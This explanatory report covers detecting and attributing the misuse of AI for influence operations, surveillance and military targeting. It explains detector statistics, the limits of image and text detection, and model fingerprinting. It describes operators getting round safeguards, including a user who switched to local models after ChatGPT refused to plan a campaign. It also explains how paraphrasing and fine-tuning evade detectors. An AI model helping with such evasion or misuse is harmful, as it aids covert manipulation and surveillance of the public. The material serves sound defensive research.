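# Detecting and Attributing the Misuse of AI Systems

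## What has to be shown, and who can see the evidence

Detecting and attributing the misuse of AI systems means establishing that someone used AI for a forbidden purpose, which system they used, and who they were. Attribution means linking content or activity to its source, which may be a model, an account, an operation, an organisation or a sponsor. The political and military side of the field covers influence operations, surveillance and military targeting. Influence operations are deceptive efforts to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Surveillance is the monitoring and profiling of people by states or the companies that sell to them. Military targeting is choosing which people and objects to attack.

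Journalists, academics, governments and social media companies were investigating such activity long before generative AI. AI developers joined them more recently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports since 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of all three activities in which people used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

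### Five claims in one accusation

In an invented case, sixty accounts on a social network praise the energy minister in similar words and with the same hashtag in the week before a ruling on electricity prices. A newspaper reports that the ministry hired a public relations firm to fake popular support with ChatGPT. The newspaper is making five claims that each need their own evidence: that AI wrote the comments, that the AI was ChatGPT, that the accounts form a single operation, that the firm ran it, and that the ministry ordered it.

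To show that AI made the comments, an investigator needs a definition of "AI-generated" and either traces in the text or a record of its production. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, points out that the term could mean that some machine-made words remain in the text, that most of the words came from a model, or that the argument came from one. If a supporter of the minister wrote a comment and had a chatbot correct the grammar, the comment meets only the first of these definitions.

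Identifying the model that produced a text requires comparing the text with the output of other models or finding it in a developer's log. The model may also differ from one item to the next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT, asked it for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini, and had ChatGPT modify a picture that Gemini appeared to have made.

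Whether the sixty accounts form one operation depends on how they behave, such as when their owners created them, when they post and what they share. They can be one operation even if none of them uses AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts on X that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT user data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI judged them likely to belong to a network it was tracking because they repeatedly amplified accounts that had posted such text. It is also easy to mistake sincere supporters for an operation, since sixty people who copy a party's talking points will sound alike.

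Identifying the firm or ministry behind an operation is harder. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) lists several levels of precision that an attribution can reach. It may establish only the country from which people staged the operation. It may tie individuals to an organisation without showing that they acted on government policy, or tie the organisation to a government, for example through a procurement contract. The most precise attribution names the people, their employer and the authority they served. Many sound investigations do not get that far. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the content and found no evidence that any government directed it.

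Schnell describes a similar slide in the classroom, from "this passage resembles machine text" to "this student used AI" to "this student broke the rules". Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs further evidence.

### What counts as misuse

From here on, misuse means using an AI system in a way that breaks its developer's policy, a platform's rules, or domestic or international law. These rules apply to different people and carry different penalties, so a finding of misuse has to specify which rule was broken.

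The clearest rules against influence operations are usually set by private companies. Meta defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal that relies centrally on fake accounts. The sixty accounts would break that rule if they were fake and coordinated, whether a person or an AI system wrote the comments. The law covers less of this behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe foreign information manipulation as "mostly non-illegal", and they find that liberal democracies have used only four kinds of legal tool: bans on certain speech such as incitement, defamation law, sanctions on foreign-owned media, and rules that protect elections. Other states have made false information a crime, often through laws that critics regard as tools for suppressing the opposition. Breaking such a law may be weak evidence that anyone was deceived.

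In most countries, police and intelligence services may lawfully intercept communications with some form of authorisation, though what counts as adequate is disputed. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, so a customer can break the policy while obeying local law. A case in Mali raised questions about both. A consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records are disclosed, and according to Anthropic the consultant had that requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic's records establish a breach of its policy and are strong evidence that the design was meant to avoid the courts. Proving that an officer unlawfully obtained a particular person's records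 would require evidence from inside the service.

The gap between company policy and law is even wider in targeting. Anthropic banned a China-based user who had built software that ranked radars, missile sites and command posts for attack, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan. The user broke a policy against weapons development, but armed forces everywhere plan against an opponent's air defences, and the law of armed conflict has no general ban on software that helps them do it. The law governs whom and what they attack, and with what precautions. Whether a strike was unlawful therefore depends on facts about the strike, such as what the commander knew and what civilian harm they expected, which proof of AI involvement does not establish.

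### Who can see what

The evidence for the five claims lies with different parties, and no single party holds all of it.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts, outputs, uploaded files, payment and connection data | What users do with the output elsewhere; work done with other models |
| Social platform | Posts, account creation dates, email and IP addresses, activity in closed groups | How users made the content; activity on other platforms |
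| Host or telecom operator | Who rents the server or line; the timing, volume and endpoints of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic; the purpose behind it |
| Outside researcher | Published posts, domain records, company registers, tenders, leaked documents | Prompts, login records, private messages |

As an AI developer, Anthropic can see an operation while its operators are planning it and writing the material, but not once it goes live. A social platform typically sees the operation only then. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adds that a platform has patterns from its earlier attributions, which help it recognise a returning actor. Intelligence services can add intercepted communications and human sources, though they may keep the finding secret to protect those sources.

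Combining two of these views can still leave a gap. OpenAI found exact matches between comments that one ChatGPT user had generated and posts by X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar, the Russian media network the user worked for. It could not confirm how the text got from the user to those accounts.

Outside researchers depend heavily on what others choose to release. Smith and colleagues note that platforms announce takedowns without releasing the technical data behind them, and that restrictions imposed in 2024 and 2025 on the interfaces researchers use to collect posts have made independent checking harder. Surveillance and targeting are even harder for outsiders to study, because the operators have no reason to publish anything.

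Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer then receives no prompts, so it has no logs to search and no account to ban. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was likely writing articles with two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 run on its own machines. Lakana 360 also ran on local models, so the finished platform kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

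Developers sometimes learn of such use by luck. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about the campaign's progress and these other models only because the user shared the reports with ChatGPT. If an operator had used only local models, OpenAI would have found nothing, so the lack of a developer's report on an operation is weak evidence that the operation did not use AI.

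### How much a positive test is worth

Investigators often begin with a test that separates suspicious items from innocent ones, and how useful its result is depends on how rare the suspicious items are. Suppose a platform holds 1,000,000 posts about electricity prices, and 10,000 of them come from an operation. The base rate, the share of examined items that are what the test looks for, is 1%. The test catches 95% of the operation's posts (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false positive rate).

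The test then flags 9,500 of the operation's posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 unrelated ones, so only 49% of its 19,400 flags are correct. An investigator who treated every flag as proof would be wrong more often than right, even though the test's maker could describe it as 95% or 99% accurate.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, the test wrongly flags only 990 posts, and a flag is right about 91% of the time. A better catch rate helps far less, because when the target is rare, even a small error rate on the innocent majority produces many false flags. If a test found all 10,000 posts but still flagged 1% of the others, its flags would be right only 50% of the time. Schnell gives a harder case, in which 1% of essays are AI-generated and the test has a 5% false positive rate. With the same 95% catch rate, a flag is then right about 16% of the time. If half the essays are AI-generated,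 a flag from the same test is right 95% of the time.

The likelihood ratio keeps the strength of the evidence apart from the base rate. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

likelihood ratio = P(flag | operation) / P(flag | innocent) = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds that a given post belongs to the operation are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 95 gives odds of 95 to 99, which is the same 49%. An investigator who has a good tip and can justify even odds before the test ends at 95 to 1, or 99%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the starting odds differ, so an investigator should state and defend the ones they used.

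Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose the account behind a flagged post was created in the same week as the rest of the cluster, and that this is twenty times as common among the operation's accounts as among innocent ones. The odds rise from 95:99 to about 19:1, a probability of 95%. This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Two detectors trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. No finite likelihood ratio produces certainty. Schnell shows that the probability that a text came from AI reaches 1 only if no human could have written it, which is a very implausible assumption for ordinary prose.

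These calculations all assume that the false positive rate is known, but it depends on whose writing is being tested. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector of AI text flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. Even if that detector had caught every machine-written passage, its likelihood ratio would have been about 1.2, so a flag would have been almost no evidence of machine writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a milder case, in which detectors set to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text exceeded that rate on ordinary web pages, although the counting method overstated the errors.

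A test can also be perfectly accurate but measure the wrong thing. A detector of AI text, for example, shows whether a post is AI-written, not whether it is deceptive. Suppose that all 10,000 of the operation's posts are AI-written, along with 5% of the 990,000 innocent posts, because some people used a chatbot to translate or tidy their own opinions. A flawless detector would flag 59,500 posts, and only 17% of them would belong to the operation.

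Deceptive content need not be AI-written. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. Of 36 sampled articles, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, and some named the wrong author. A detector that correctly labelled a copied academic article as human writing would still miss the deception.

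### When the true source is not on the list

Identifying a model or an actor means choosing from a list of candidates, and the result depends on who or what is on the list. In closed-set identification, the investigator knows that the true source is on the list and only has to find the best match. In open-set identification, the true source may not be on the list, so the method must allow the investigator to conclude that none of the candidates is the source.

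Suppose an investigator wants to know which of three models wrote a comment and considers them equally likely beforehand. The comment has a probability of 0.008 under model A and 0.001 under each of the others, so model A has an 80% chance of being the source. Adding a fourth candidate, a modified open-weight model that the investigator had never heard of, with the same starting chance and a probability of 0.03, lowers model A's chance to 20%. The 80% was correct only if the list was complete, and nobody can compile a complete list because anyone can modify an open-weight model and keep the result private.

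Analysts can make the same mistake when they attribute a campaign to a government. Microsoft warns that several countries often share priorities, and that some run false flag operations, which plant evidence to make the work look like someone else's. An analyst who compares a campaign only with the habits of Russia, China and Iran will find that one of them is the closest match, even if a domestic marketing agency ran the campaign.

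## Testing whether content was made by AI

A detector is a classifier that estimates whether content came from AI without relying on any mark planted in it. It uses average differences between AI-generated and human-made text, images and sound. Because these differences hold only on average, how much a result can be trusted depends on the detector's error rates for the kind of content being tested.

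### How text detectors work

One family of text detectors measures predictability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually picking a likely one, while people pick unlikely words more often. The detector runs the text through a language model of its own and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

s(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

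Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the scoring model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A five-token comment with the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.5 scores −1.11. A less predictable wording with the probabilities 0.5, 0.01, 0.2, 0.02 and 0.3 scores −2.40. With a cut-off of −2, the detector flags only the first.

A legal notice or a familiar slogan is predictable no matter who wrote it. Binoculars, an open detector that many studies test, tries to allow for this by using a second model. It divides the text's measured surprise under one model by the surprise that the other model's predictions would produce at the same points. A low ratio means that the wording is more predictable than expected for that passage.

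The other family consists of trained classifiers. A developer collects human-written and AI-written texts, labels them, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The network can learn patterns of phrasing and structure that no one specified, but it may do badly on languages, genres or generators missing from its training set. According to the research group Epoch AI, two of the main commercial products, Pangram and Originality.ai, are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies across the text.

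### Results on full-length text

The best commercial detectors make few errors on a few hundred words of ordinary English. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. They also tested them on matching passages from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude 4 models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre, and the other two flagged less than 3%. An older open classifier, trained on the output of GPT-2, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%.

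These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each genre after seeing the scores. An investigator with a text of unknown origin cannot do this. With a single cut-off of 0.5 for all genres, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with less than 5% in any genre when the cut-offs were chosen separately.

Epoch AI ran a similar test with the detectors' June 2026 versions and newer generators (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using each product's default verdict. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%, or a little more, since the passages came from only 99 authors. All three products detected at least 99% of the AI text written from a plain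 prompt. When the model was imitating a particular author, they missed 10% to 18% of the text, including about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

Free detectors vary far more. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors often flagged non-native writers' English as AI-generated, and many people concluded that all detectors do this. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors at their default settings on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT (another predictability test), and 99.8% for the plain log-probability score given above. So the harm to non-native writers depends heavily on the tool and its cut-off. Because the study had no native writers for comparison, it can't show how much more often detectors wrongly flag non-native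 writers than native ones.

The same study shows that detectors respond to a text's style as well as its origin. After a human editor corrected the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%.

### Editing, paraphrase and other languages

Many people write a text themselves and have AI improve it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but after AI lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are errors depends on how the investigator defines "AI-generated". *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that developers should therefore build and test detectors for a specific use.

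Some products have a "mixed" label for such cases, which investigators should not read as a weaker form of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays from before ChatGPT to check GPTZero and Pangram. Both had low false positive rates for the label "AI". Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as a detection. GPTZero's rose only a little, but increased about tenfold when less confident verdicts also counted.

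Rewriting hides much AI-generated text from detectors, though results differ between studies. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still detected nearly all the longer ones. In the test on abstracts, fewer than 4% of the AI-edited versions were still detectable after rewriting. The studies used different texts and rewriting methods, so a detector that works against one rewriting tool may not work against another.

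Paraphrasing can also make human writing look AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set each detector to flag 1% of human documents and then paraphrased the documents. The share flagged rose to 14% for Binoculars and to between 7% and 20% for three versions of Fast-DetectGPT. Studies that alter only the AI text miss this error.

Translation raises similar problems. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages, using text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. It scored them by F1, which combines precision with the share of items found. A detector that gave every text the same label would score about 33. Binoculars scored 75.9 on unaltered text and 53.5 on text that had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back. The best trained classifier averaged 95.6 across all the tests, but it was trained on the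 benchmark's own data. Trained classifiers' scores also fell more than those of predictability tests on languages they had not been trained on.

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) reports that three detectors caught, on average, about three quarters of AI-generated social media posts, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian. These rates alone do not show how likely a flagged post is to be AI-generated.

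### Why short posts are hard

A predictability score is an average, and an average of ten tokens fluctuates much more than an average of 200. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when someone sets a cut-off on long text and applies it to short text. If human writing has the same average score at every length, the false positive rate at length n is

α(n) = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

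where n₀ is the length used to set the cut-off, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the cut-off at that length. For a 1% false positive rate, z is 2.33. On passages a quarter as long, the cut-off is only 1.16 standard deviations from the average, and the false positive rate is 12.2%.

They then tested real detectors on encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews, with AI text from two small open-weight models. The table shows their results for Binoculars with a target false positive rate of 5%. The last column shows the catch rate divided by the false positive rate, both measured after the researchers reset the cut-off for each length.

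| Length in tokens | False positives with the 200-token cut-off | AI text caught with a cut-off for that length | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% | 7.1 |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 8.7 |

Resetting the cut-off controls the false positives, but a flag on a ten-token post still less than doubles the odds that AI wrote it, because so short a text contains little evidence. With the plain log-probability score, short human texts instead look less predictable because the scoring model has little context, so the 200-token cut-off flags only 1% of them but also misses nearly all the AI text. Janga and Zhan estimate that this detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text at a 5% false positive rate. They recommend that a detector return "not enough text" at any length where its catch rate is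 too low.

Trained classifiers can do better. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that the classifier Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human text in any genre and missed at most 7% of AI-written reviews and blog posts. However, the AI-written passages came from general-purpose models that had not been trained to write in a particular platform's style.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested whether detectors could recognise AI-written social media posts. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 contentious topics, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine, and compared them with real posts from before March 2022. A classifier trained on matching examples recognised posts from standard models with up to 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly when they first fine-tuned the models on ordinary tweets, training them a little further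 to match that style. Detectors without access to the fine-tuned model did particularly badly. An influence operation would have no reason to share its model, so investigators will rarely have the conditions that produced the 99% figure.

Testing many posts from one account raises the chance of a false positive. If a test has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an innocent person with 50 posts has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. An investigator should therefore compare the account's share of flagged posts with the share for similar innocent accounts.

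### Estimating the AI-written share of a collection

It is easier to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written than to judge one item, because known error rates can be subtracted from a total. Let p be the true AI-written share, q the share the detector flags, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The flags consist of AI texts caught and human texts wrongly flagged:

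q = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that an open version of Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated text on independent benchmarks and flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. At those rates, if it flags 10% of a collection of English pages, the estimated AI-generated share is (0.10 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 8.1%. With a random sample of 10,000 pages, the margin of error from sampling is about plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. This estimate is useful for the collection as a whole, but only 59% of the individual flags are correct, so a flag is a poor basis for accusing any one author.

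The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates. If the true false positive rate were 5.5%, the estimate would fall to 6.7%, and at 3.5% it would rise to 9.4%. An analyst who used the 1% rate the researchers aimed for when they set the detector's cut-off would get 12.6%. A larger sample does not reduce the error that comes from using a wrong rate.

The false positive rate can also differ within one collection. The same detector flagged 28.5% of early pages that combined English with another language. Its errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. The researchers estimated error rates separately by language, length, type of domain and how well connected the site was. They concluded that about 24% of the web pages they could sample in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. A high share of such text in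 a set of political posts would mean little without a comparable figure for ordinary posts on the same subject.

### Images, video and audio

Image detectors use three methods. The first is to look for regular patterns that generators can leave in an image's fine detail, which show up when software separates the image into coarse and fine components (its frequency spectrum). The second is to check for physically impossible scenes. For example, if a scene has a single small light source, straight lines through points on objects and the matching points on their shadows should meet at the light's position in the picture. The third is to train a classifier on labelled examples, as is done for text. Video detectors usually score individual frames and combine the results, and some also look for unnatural changes between frames. Audio detectors apply similar methods to the frequencies and timing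 of speech.

Social media platforms shrink and compress uploads, which removes fine detail and adds new patterns. Physical checks are less affected, but they only work on scenes with suitable geometry, and ordinary editing can also make a photo fail them.

Most benchmarks use fakes made in a laboratory. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) instead tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated as political material, mostly in the United States. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of 74.8% on images and 73.7% on video. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random authentic item, so guessing would yield 50%. Both the real and the fake images had different frequency spectra from those in laboratory collections, which helps explain the weak results.

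Commercial tools did better on images. Reality Defender reached an AUC of 95.8% and an accuracy of 93.5%. But accuracy is a poor guide because about 86% of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been about 86% accurate. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat that on images, and none of the three tested on video beat the equivalent figure of about 82%. General-purpose chatbots were competitive, with GPT-5 reaching an AUC of 96.6% on images and 85.3% on video. Lin and colleagues suggest that online search may have helped some of the chatbots. A search would not find a fact-check for a fake released an hour earlier.

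The test gives only a rough estimate of false positive rates because it included about 32 authentic images and 32 authentic videos. The published rates imply that Reality Defender wrongly flagged four of the authentic images, but its true false positive rate could be much higher or lower than in this small sample.

Further compression and blurring hardly changed most detectors' results. The researchers think this is probably because the platforms had already degraded the files, so the finding does not show that compression is harmless. They tested the commercial tools in September 2025, and both tools and generators have changed since. They also left out fakes that relied on synthetic audio, so these figures don't apply to a leaked voice recording.

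### Human judges and surface habits

Most people cannot reliably recognise AI text. In a study by Dawkins and colleagues, 250 online participants judged posts from standard and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. They were right about posts from the fine-tuned versions 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Experience with AI-generated text helps people recognize it in longer pieces. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes a pilot study in which only one of five annotators was good at telling AI-generated articles from human-written ones, and that person edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then recruited more people with similar backgrounds and kept those who passed a test. Their results therefore show how well selected experts can do, and a newsroom that relies on an expert should first test that person on texts of known origin.

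Popular advice often relies on single habits, such as em-dashes or stock phrases. These can raise suspicion, but people use them too, and they are easy to remove. At least one influence operator had em-dashes removed from AI-written text. Dawkins and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes such cues. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every AI post has more of a feature than every human post, standard GPT-4o scored 0.92 for emojis and 0.26 for hashtags. After fine-tuning, the emoji score was 0.05 and the hashtag score was −0.29. The AI posts then tended to have fewer hashtags than the human ones, so treating many hashtags as a sign of AI would have led an investigator to the wrong accounts.

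### When genuine work is called fake

A false accusation can do damage before anyone resolves it. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and no one had reached a conclusive finding when *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* described the case that month. Drafts, notes and a document's edit history are better evidence in such disputes than a second detector score, because they record how the author produced the work.

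People harmed by a genuine photograph or video have a motive to call it fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit was AI-made. Other people's photographs and videos of the rally showed the same crowd. An army accused of a massacre could make the same claim about genuine evidence, and the claim becomes more believable as fakes spread.

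Detectors are weak protection against fake videos. In the test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 classified 37% of the fake videos as real, and the published rates imply that it classified 30 of the 32 authentic ones as real. A "real" classification therefore multiplies the odds that a video is authentic by only about 2.5. Independent recordings of the same event, a match with the location, and an earlier copy of the file usually provide stronger evidence.

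### A procedure for testing disputed content

In the invented case of the sixty accounts that praised an energy minister, the newspaper would first need to define what it means by AI-written. It would then collect the earliest copy of each comment, in full and in the original language, because screenshots, reposts and translations can add or remove the traces a detector measures. For an image or video, the investigator would look for the first upload or ask the person who recorded it for the original file.

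The next task is to choose detectors validated on text of the same language, genre and length, and to set the cut-offs before looking at the results. Two detectors of different types are more useful than two similar ones. In a set of 1.77 million early English web pages, Binoculars and the open Pangram model flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But their misses overlapped, so two negative results are weaker evidence than they seem.

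Matched controls show how the detectors behave on this material. The newspaper could collect comments about electricity prices from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with similar lengths and from similar users, and run them through the same detectors. Janga and Zhan turn such controls into a simple measure:

P-value = (1 + number of human controls scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

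If four of 999 human comments score at least as high as the disputed one, the p-value is 0.005, so about one human comment in 200 would score that high. It is not the probability that a human wrote the disputed comment. A test with a 1% false positive rate needs at least 99 human comments for comparison. In Janga and Zhan's tests with a 5% target, the actual rate usually fell between about 2% and 10% with 100 comparison comments, and between about 4% and 6% with 1,000.

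The controls have to resemble the disputed material closely. With a single cut-off for mixed 50-token texts, the log-probability detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia texts but only 0.8% of human-written news texts. The newspaper also needs AI-written controls from several models, since a detector that rarely flags human text may also miss machine text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, predictability tests with cut-offs set on human-written Kazakh wrongly flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages, but they also missed much of the machine text.

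Suppose the detector flags 150 of the accounts' 300 comments, 3% of the human controls and 60% of the AI controls. The estimated AI-written share is (0.50 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or 82%, with a margin of error of about 10 points from sampling alone. Comments from the same account resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. The newspaper could report that most of the comments were probably AI-written if its AI controls resemble what the operation would have produced. It should publish the detector versions, the test dates, the control results and the number of comments too short to judge. It should not name any individual commenter as an AI user based only on a flag.

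## Identifying which model produced the content

An investigator can identify a model in two ways. Passive attribution compares published content with samples from known models. Active probing sends chosen questions to a live bot or service and compares its replies with those of known models. Both look for a model fingerprint, an unplanned regularity in a model's outputs or behaviour. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a planted signal such as a watermark, the conclusion is generally probabilistic. Fingerprint matching can link a text to an unrelated model or miss a true match.

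### How passive attribution works

Researchers give the same prompts to every candidate model and collect the responses. They turn each response into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the average sentence length or how often a certain word appears. They then train a classifier to use these features to identify which model produced a response, and test it on responses left out of training.

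In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of eight models wrote an answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The models came from different families and included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts. The researchers put all the answers to a prompt in either the training or the test data, so they never tested the classifier on a paraphrase of an answer it had learned from.

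The researchers used four groups of features, separately and combined. They also altered the responses in different ways to see which features survived. In one test, they removed surface cues: the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis. In another, a language model paraphrased the whole response. The table shows the percentage of responses that the classifier matched to the right model.

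| Features | Unaltered | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, length and punctuation | 52.4 | 25.6 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Words and short character sequences | 80.1 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Meaning, as a language model encodes it | 66.0 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| All four combined | 81.4 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 55.9 |

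Readers notice layout and punctuation most easily, but these cues were the least useful once someone had cleaned up the text. Word choice remained much more useful. If the classifier's errors are spread evenly across the seven wrong models, its attribution of an unaltered response has a likelihood ratio of about 31 against any one other model (0.814 / 0.027). After both alterations, the ratio is about 9.

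About 95% of the responses were longer than 50 words, but many social media posts are shorter. When the researchers kept only 50 words of each paraphrased and stripped response, accuracy fell to about 22% for words from the beginning or middle and 27% for words from the end. Under the same assumption about mistakes, these accuracies give a likelihood ratio between 2 and 3. Unaltered text gave better results at every length, but even an unaltered ten-word comment will contain very little evidence.

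Accuracy also depends on the task. On one set of prompts, the classifier identified the model behind 95% of arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of rewrites of a given text and 39% of summaries that combined several sources, because those tasks leave a model less freedom over what to write. An influence operation that has a model rewrite existing news articles is therefore harder to attribute than one that asks for original opinion pieces. The classifier was tested on each of the four sets of prompts after training only on the other three, and its accuracy averaged 75.5%.

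Fingerprints carry over poorly between languages. Training and testing the classifier within Persian or within Chinese gave the same pattern of results as in English. When it was trained in one of the three languages and tested in another, it identified the correct model between 20% and 39% of the time. That test used the combined features without words and character sequences, which depend on the script. An investigator with Persian posts therefore needs Persian samples from every candidate model.

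### Related models

Models from one developer are harder to tell apart because they often share training data and methods. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models. Using the combined features, they identified the correct model for between 61% and 72% of responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The hardest pair to tell apart was the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. These results don't justify naming an exact version based on a few texts.

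Identification is harder still with distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", often by using the teacher's outputs as training data. Modarres and colleagues could separate students from their teachers 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Who's Behind the Text?* For each of six student models, their method assigned between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right teacher.

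The difference comes from the list of candidates. Modarres and colleagues gave the classifier samples from both the student and the teacher. Ko and colleagues gave theirs samples from only the three teacher families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the nearest match for a student's text was usually its teacher. An investigator who didn't know about the student would have concluded that the teacher wrote the text.

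### New and unlisted models

Developers release new versions so often that any classifier soon has to handle text from models it wasn't trained on. Ko and colleagues tried to make attribution more durable by adapting a small language model separately to each of five model families. Their method calculates how probable each word of a disputed text is under each adapted model, limits the influence of any single word, and attributes the text to the family with the best overall score.

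A classifier trained on the oldest of four versions in each model family, using texts of 90 to 220 words, was right 99.7% of the time on new texts from the same versions and 98.0% when the genre and the instructions changed. Its accuracy fell to 84.3% on later versions, and to 74.3% when the genre and the version both changed. Investigators usually face that last condition, and they can learn little about it from a published accuracy of 99%.

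In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed leading chatbots stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which model had written each, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those by models from eight other developers. It rarely named the exact model. It did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead.

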